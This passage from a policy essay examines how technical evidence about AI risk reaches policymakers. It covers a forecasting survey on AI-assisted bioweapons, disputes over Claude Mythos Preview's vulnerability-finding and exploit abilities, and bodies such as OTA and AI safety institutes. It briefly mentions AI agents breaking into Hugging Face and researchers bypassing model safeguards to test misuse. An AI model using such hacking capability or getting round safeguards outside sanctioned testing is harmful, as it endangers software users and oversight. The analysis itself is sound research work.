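| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The virologists knew the laboratory work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because people who do a job every day forget how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this one trial does not show that virologists are bad judges of biological risk.

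Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 made no change. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median would rise to 0.7%.

The 0.3% is surprisingly low because, by the time of this survey, AI had already passed the test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5% a year. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. But it would be unwise for a policy brief to quote 1.5% as the current risk because AI has passed the test. The experts who gave that figure may have assumed that by the time AI passed, it would also be useful in a laboratory.

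### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It wrote that models had become strikingly good at finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them, and that the new one "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, but did not release it to the public. It called the programme Project Glasswing and provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

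The claim soon reached policymakers. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opened by stating as fact that the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged governments to treat Mythos and the trend behind it as a "national security risk requiring urgent action". It cited independent evaluations as well as Anthropic's own.

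At least one of those evaluations came from a body with the staff and access to run its own tests on the model, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps, so policy organisations did not have to rely only on a company's claims. But the institute tested the model in practice environments, so the results did not show how much better Mythos was at finding new flaws in real software.

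### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together all the public evidence Epoch AI could find. It first separates two abilities that the word "hacking" covers. One is discovering a weakness in software, and the other is developing an exploit, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

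For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and plotted models' scores over time. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch AI concluded that this half of Anthropic's claim was clearly true.

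The review also explained why some sceptics had thought the two models were equally good. Several published scores for Mythos Preview came from an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners, so one of the sceptics' main arguments was partly based on the weaker version. Many of the older tests were also so easy for both models that they could not show which was better.

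Working this out took technical knowledge. One of the benchmarks, ExploitGym, has 898 real flaws, but its makers told Epoch AI that a model could achieve the required result with only about 60–70% of them. A score of 60% is therefore close to the highest achievable, although a layperson would think it mediocre. Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum and checked that its conclusions would hold for any maximum of 50% or more.

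The evidence on discovery was much weaker, because there was no good public benchmark for it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Much of this rise may have come from funding rather than better models. Project Glasswing had also given companies a great deal of money to search with, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Nobody had tested an older model with equal funding as a comparison, and the MIT experiment had also lacked a comparison group.

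Other evidence was mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos to be as good as elite security researchers. A start-up called AISLE claimed that even small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw in a short extract is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools, but several AI tools had already searched curl, so few easy flaws can have been left.

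Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been very good too. Its main advantages were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a video about Mythos soon after its launch. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later described himself as "50/50" on whether he had been too alarmist.

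The distinction between discovery and exploits affects which remedy a policy brief should recommend. If AI mainly speeds up exploits, criminals can attack sooner after a flaw becomes public, and organisations that are slow to install updates, as many hospitals are, face the most danger. The best remedy may then be money and staff for faster updates. If AI mainly finds unknown flaws, the companies and volunteers who write the software need help first. A legislator who read only of a "leap in hacking" could not tell which of these remedies to choose.

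### Counting flaws and fixes

By November critics were judging Mythos by the results of Project Glasswing. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck compared 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed, about 0.6%. VulnCheck had also traced 442 officially registered flaws to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have used two of them.

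The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November shows very different figures. Anthropic had told software maintainers about 5,087 flaws, and they had released fixes for 629, or about 12%. Both sets of numbers are accurate. The 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them, so the 0.6% is weak evidence of the quality of the reports. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explained the gap between 217 and 629 by comparing VulnCheck's article with Anthropic's page. VulnCheck had counted only findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic also counted other flaws for which maintainers had released a fix. KIberblick added that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

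Anthropic reported that 94.2% of findings were real, but this covers only the 6,376 that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without this outside review, and warned that some might be false. By November, the maintainers of curl had published 34 reports from Anthropic. They had rejected 19, rated six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

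The public ledger covers only open-source software and leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Project Glasswing as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws.

People also made simple arithmetic errors as they repeated the figures. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) wrote that Anthropic had reported 4,866 of 5,276 confirmed flaws to maintainers, and called this almost 13%. The correct figure is 92%; the 13% comes from dividing by all 37,966 candidates.

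None of these counts is a good test of Anthropic's original claim. The number of fixes depends on how quickly maintainers, many of them volunteers, can handle reports. Attackers' limited use of the flaws is also weak evidence, because Anthropic normally tells maintainers about a flaw before it publishes the details. VulnCheck's figures are more relevant to a different claim, that giving defenders early access to a powerful model makes everyone safer. If reports arrive much faster than maintainers can check them, early access will achieve less than its supporters hope.

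### Who found the weaknesses

The people who found these problems needed very different skills.

| Weakness | Who found or explained it | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| No control group in the 2023 experiments | A pseudonymous blogger | Reading the cited sources, basic research method |
| Laboratory trial too small to detect a moderate benefit | Hong and colleagues | Statistics |
| Sceptics' use of scores from an early version of Mythos | Epoch AI | Detailed knowledge of AI benchmarks |
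| Rise in recorded flaws possibly due to extra spending | Epoch AI | Research method, some knowledge of security work |
| 217 fixes counted instead of 629 | KIberblick | Comparing two public web pages |

An organisation without technical staff could have noticed the missing control group, compared the two counts of fixes, and asked whether companies had simply spent more money looking for flaws. It would probably have needed outside help to assess the laboratory trial's statistical power, but from a statistician rather than an AI engineer. Only the work on the Mythos benchmarks clearly required people who know how such tests work. Epoch AI employs several engineers, and the makers of a benchmark answered its questions.

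So a lack of technical staff is a poor explanation for the weak evidence in the biological case, and a better one for the confusion about Mythos. But even technical staff could misread the Mythos figures. A vulnerability researcher wrote VulnCheck's analysis, yet he compared the number of fixes with a total made up mostly of unchecked candidates. He had set out to discover whether Anthropic's claims were overhyped, and may have examined the number less closely because it supported his suspicion.

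The blogger's audit required patience but little specialised knowledge. It covered only the citations about biological weapons, and the blogger was unwilling to check the rest of the paper without being paid. Authors and reviewers at a policy organisation also have deadlines, and checking a footnote that cites a respectable university rarely seems like the best use of their time. An organisation with many engineers could still publish the same footnote if none of them had the job of reading the sources.

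Some checks also cannot be done right away. Epoch AI published its review nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement and relied partly on harder benchmarks that had appeared since. An aide advising a legislator in the week of the announcement could not have settled the question by calling a better-qualified think tank, because part of the evidence did not exist yet.

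## Ways of supplying technical knowledge to policy

The aide with the hospital brief needs someone who understands the break-in test, has no stake in the result and can answer within two days. Governments and policy organisations have tried several ways to provide such people, from permanent offices that serve a whole legislature to a single fellow in a senator's office. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these arrangements makes advice about AI more accurate, so anyone choosing between them has to judge by how they work and what has happened to them so far. The rough ratings in this table are based on the same evidence.

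| Arrangement | Technical skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory office for a legislature | Broad, but rarely at the forefront of AI | High if both parties oversee it | Days for a question, months or years for a study |
| Government testing body | Among the highest outside the companies | Needs ministers for money and companies for access | Days or weeks once it has the model |
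| International expert panel | High in many fields | High if the writers control the text | About a year |
| Engineer on a think tank's staff | High in one or two fields | Same as the think tank's | Hours |
| Outside reviewer | Can match the subject of each brief | Depends on who picks the reviewer | Days or weeks |
| Fellow in a legislator's office | Varies with the fellow | Depends on the funder and the fellow's next job | Hours |

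### Advisory offices for legislatures

Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. The heads of congressional committees requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports, according to Transformer. The requesting committee received the full text, and every member of Congress could read a summary. The OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years and also answered simpler questions quickly.

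The balanced board made it hard for either party to dismiss a report as the other side's work. The OTA could also withstand pressure from the executive branch. In 1984 Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote in a paper for the OTA that a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. President Reagan was promoting such a shield, and the Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn. The OTA asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it.

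The board could not protect the OTA from Congress, which stopped funding it in 1995. Republicans had won both houses in 1994, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted a smaller government. Closing the OTA let Congress start by cutting its own budget. Some members also complained that the office's full studies took too long to be useful for legislation, or suspected it of leaning towards the Democrats.

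Closing the OTA saved only $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, which is slightly more than Meta and Google together spent on lobbying in 2025. The office had averaged about 33 reports a year, so each cost at most about $670,000 on average. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million and would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did. Kevin Kosar thinks the main obstacle is political, because voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff.

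The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the OTA's work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the OTA. He doesn't expect offices like this to attract people at the forefront of AI, although their staff could still know far more than the average legislator. Staff with that knowledge could probably ask whether the practice networks in the hospital brief resembled real ones, but not repeat the test.

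Germany kept its equivalent, a technology assessment office that a research institute in Karlsruhe runs for the Bundestag. Transformer credits this with making Germany one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. An office that already has staff and a procedure can begin work at once, whereas Congress would have had to find the people first. But during those six months OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. An early study is also useful only if it changes what legislators do, which is much harder to establish than when it was published.

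### Government testing bodies

Advisory offices mostly read other people's research, while AI safety institutes run their own tests. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies that focus on advanced AI and have no power to regulate it. By October 2024, the British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

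The British institute had to compete with AI companies for staff, but the civil service normally hires slowly. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Commission, which makes sure that government jobs are filled on merit through fair and open competition. The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, usually for a fixed period. The Commission let the institute hire a small number of people for defined types of role without a full competition, as long as they passed several technical and behavioural interviews.

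The Commission monitored these appointments and limited their number, though it later raised the limit and has since offered similar arrangements to other organisations. It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. These safeguards are sensible because managers who can hire whomever they like within a week could easily hire their friends. The Commission calls the pilot a success but does not say how many people the institute hired this way or how long they stayed.

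The institute is also exempt from the usual limits on civil-service pay. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for research scientists and engineers, offers between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of an ordinary base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the total. The government's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so at that level it is worth about £21,600 a year instead of about £42,000 on the full amount.

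Leading AI companies can pay far more, especially in shares, so the advertisement also lists benefits that most other employers can't offer, such as direct contact with the Prime Minister's office and freedom from the pressure to ship a product. Another is access to several companies' models before release, which may matter most to someone who wants to study the newest systems.

The best evidence that this approach works is the institute's own evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The evaluation shows that a government can assemble a capable team, but not that the team helped ministers make better decisions.

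The institute's weakest point is its dependence on the companies. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Araujo and his co-authors thought such closeness had been productive but might affect the impartiality of safety institutes. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill has a reason not to publish anything that would make them less willing to cooperate.

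Governments can interrupt access too. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico story that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from British testers until American authorities had examined them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute. Neither company had confirmed the story when Kelly's article appeared.

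A month later the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This will pay for more testing and research, but it does not oblige American companies to hand over their models. The package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The conflict of interest is milder than it would be at the institute, because the lab will detect biological threats rather than judge the companies, but the companies' contribution could still be worth twice the government's.

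Legislators may also find it harder than ministers to reach the institute's experts, because the institute works for a government department, whereas the OTA worked for the legislature. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. One delayed meeting is a small matter, but the institute's leaders have a more direct route to the head of government. At the end of November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

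The American institute is much worse off. It has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, head of the government's standards institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

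The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, so the aide can't read what its staff now find. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House could tone down findings to suit the technology industry, as critics fear, but being closer to the President could also bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, as others think.

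Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it. That would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or change its purpose, but would give it limited protection against Congress. Congress closed the OTA by giving it no money, and the law that created the office is still in force.

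### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of that account, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Its review process is among the most clearly documented in AI policy.

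More than 30 people write the text, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Outside specialists review early drafts, which the writers then combine and send to three groups: a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, a set of senior academic advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The company reviewers for 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and the civil-society reviewers included GovAI and RAND. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", so neither a government's nominee nor an AI company can veto a sentence.

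The nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the finished report recommends no particular policy. The main reason for separating evidence from recommendations is to give governments with different aims an account of the evidence they can all use. China, the European Union and Britain each nominated an expert, and they are more likely to agree on what an experiment found than on what the law should be. If the panel also had to approve recommendations, members who disliked a proposed rule would have a reason to dispute the evidence for it. The separation also keeps scientific experts to the questions they know about.

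However, leaving out recommendations does not remove every policy judgement, because someone has to decide which risks to cover. The 2025 edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effect on the environment. The 2026 edition dropped these as separate topics to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that this allows more depth and avoids repeating the work of a United Nations panel. Someone who thinks biased hiring software is more urgent could reasonably see this choice as taking a side.

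Readers also have to trust that the writers handled criticism fairly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments helped to inspire the AI report, publishes reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. The AI report's team does not appear to do the same, so outsiders can't tell whether the writers had good reasons for accepting or rejecting an objection from OpenAI. The writers are also not fully independent, because Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat.

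A process this thorough is slow. The 2026 edition came out in February and reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An aide could use the report to learn what researchers knew about AI and hacking at the start of the year, but not to check a brief about a model released last week. Smaller panels can respond faster, such as Canada's group of about a dozen AI experts who regularly advise policymakers.

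### Letting more people check the evidence

In July 2025, twenty AI and policy researchers, most of them at American universities, pointed out that AI policy has few established ways to decide whether evidence is credible. Medical reviewers can use a standard system that grades a body of evidence by how it was produced and how consistent the results are. The researchers thought the International AI Safety Report was well placed to do something similar for AI. Its writers already judge a source partly by how openly it describes its methods and limitations, because much important AI research appears without peer review.

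They also proposed that companies and outside testers publish the conditions of each test, including whether the company paid the testers, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they were free to publish bad news. The aide would need no technical training to see from such a statement that a reassuring result came from three days' work under a confidentiality agreement.

They also propose a legal "safe harbour" for researchers who act in good faith and responsibly report the problems they find, so that more people could check a company's claims. To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to get round its safeguards, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company can then close their accounts or take them to court. Security researchers in the United States already have some similar protection. With a safe harbour, a university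 team could repeat the break-in test without asking the company's permission, though only after the company had released the model.

### Inside policy organisations

A think tank cannot create a public institute, but it can change how it produces its own briefs. The quickest way to get technical advice is to have an engineer on staff, who can catch a weak claim before a colleague builds an argument on it. However, engineers with relevant experience are expensive, and a London think tank would be competing with salaries at the AI Security Institute and AI companies. One engineer also can't cover hacking, biology and chip design, and even Epoch AI needed outside help with its review of Mythos.

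Outside review costs less and lets a think tank choose a suitable expert for each brief. RAND, for example, has published research standards and sends its reports to reviewers who did not work on them. Most AI policy organisations publish much less about how they check their work, so a reader usually can't tell whether anyone with technical knowledge saw a brief before publication. Names in the acknowledgements are weak evidence, because they don't show what those people read or whether the author took their advice.

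A small organisation could copy the order in which the International AI Safety Report's reviewers work. For the hospital brief, a security researcher would check the two paragraphs about the break-in test before anyone wrote a recommendation. A former official and the head of a hospital's IT department would then read the whole draft. This might take a week, mostly spent waiting. If the deadline were two days away, the author could at least phone the security researcher and read out the main claim.

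Reviewers usually read the draft but not the works it cites, so somebody needs time to open the few sources the conclusion depends on, as the blogger did with GovAI's 2023 paper. The organisation also needs a rule for what happens when a reviewer objects and the author disagrees.

Joint authorship gives technical experts more power, because they can refuse to put their names to a claim. It can also bring knowledge back to the organisation. Luca Righetti's work on the laboratory trial with novices, for example, gave GovAI someone who knew the trial's limits first-hand. People from policy organisations also helped write the International AI Safety Report, including Elizabeth Seger, the lead author of the 2023 GovAI paper, who is now at the think tank Demos. But people tend to write with those who already agree with them, and co-authors who share an assumption are less likely to question it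 than a sceptical reviewer is.

Fellowships place technical experts in policymakers' offices. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and Britain's science department has fellowships that bring people from industry into government for a year. An aide who works alongside a fellow could get a first opinion on the hospital brief within hours. The quality of that opinion would depend on whether the fellow knew about security, and the aide might also want to know who paid for the fellowship. The office loses the fellow's knowledge when the fellowship ends, unless it can offer a permanent job.

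Short courses reach more people. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff, and a network co-sponsored by the Foundation for American Innovation takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A few days of teaching can help people ask better questions, but it isn't enough to let them judge the answers to difficult questions.

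### Why plain summaries are not enough

Academics who want to influence policy are often told to "translate" their research, which usually means making it shorter and simpler. In *Internet Policy Review*, Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer (2025) argued that this is not enough. They studied two attempts to bring researchers and policymakers together. One was the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had more than 290 member companies and organisations, as well as state and local governments. According to NIST, its members worked on subjects such as testing models and identifying AI-generated content. The other was the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, in which Data & Society connects researchers with public officials.

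The authors concluded that research reaches policy through relationships, and that researchers, officials and practitioners do not meet on equal terms. They recommended existing ways for researchers to work with government that many academics may not know about. The 1970 law under which the White House borrowed Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University is one example.

Their conclusion fits Collins and Evans's finding that people acquire expertise mostly by talking to specialists. A clear one-page summary of the break-in test might still omit whether the model had hints, but an aide who knew one of the researchers could ask. The researcher would also learn from the aide, for example that the committee votes on Thursday and can change only one clause.

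Three of the four authors worked at Data & Society, so they were partly assessing their own institute's programme. Two case studies can show how such collaborations succeed or break down, but not how much better the resulting policies are. People in these relationships also influence each other. A consortium of more than 290 members gives AI companies regular contact with officials too, and large companies can probably send people to more of its meetings than a university department can.

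Researchers could measure the effect of some of these arrangements without much difficulty. A fellowship programme with more willing host offices than fellows could choose the hosts by lottery. A year later, it could give staff in the offices with and without fellows the same ten policy briefs, some containing a claim that the cited source did not support, and count how many of these errors each group found. A think tank could run a smaller version by sending a randomly chosen half of its drafts to a technical reviewer, then paying someone outside the organisation to check the footnotes in all of them.
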